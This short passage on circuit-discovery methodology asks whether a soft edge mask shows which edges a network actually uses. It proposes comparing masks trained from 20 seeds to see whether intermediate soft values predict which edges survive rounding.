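"What the soft mask implied" can refer to the network's output or to which edges the model uses. Researchers can check the output by running the network before and after rounding. But a single mask may not imply anything definite about which edges the model uses, because an edge at 0.4 in one run could be at 0 in the next and at 1 in a third, with the same final score. The 0.4 then describes only one solution, and rounding it correctly would not establish whether the model needs the edge.

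Repeated runs could show whether the soft values carry information that rounding discards. Researchers could train 20 masks from different seeds, group the edges by their soft value in one run, and count how often each group survives rounding in the other 19. If edges at 0.4 survive more often than edges at 0.1 and less often than edges at 0.9, the soft values do carry such information, and researchers should report them alongside the circuit. If edges at 0.4 survive no more often than edges at 0.1, those values probably reflect where one run happened to stop.
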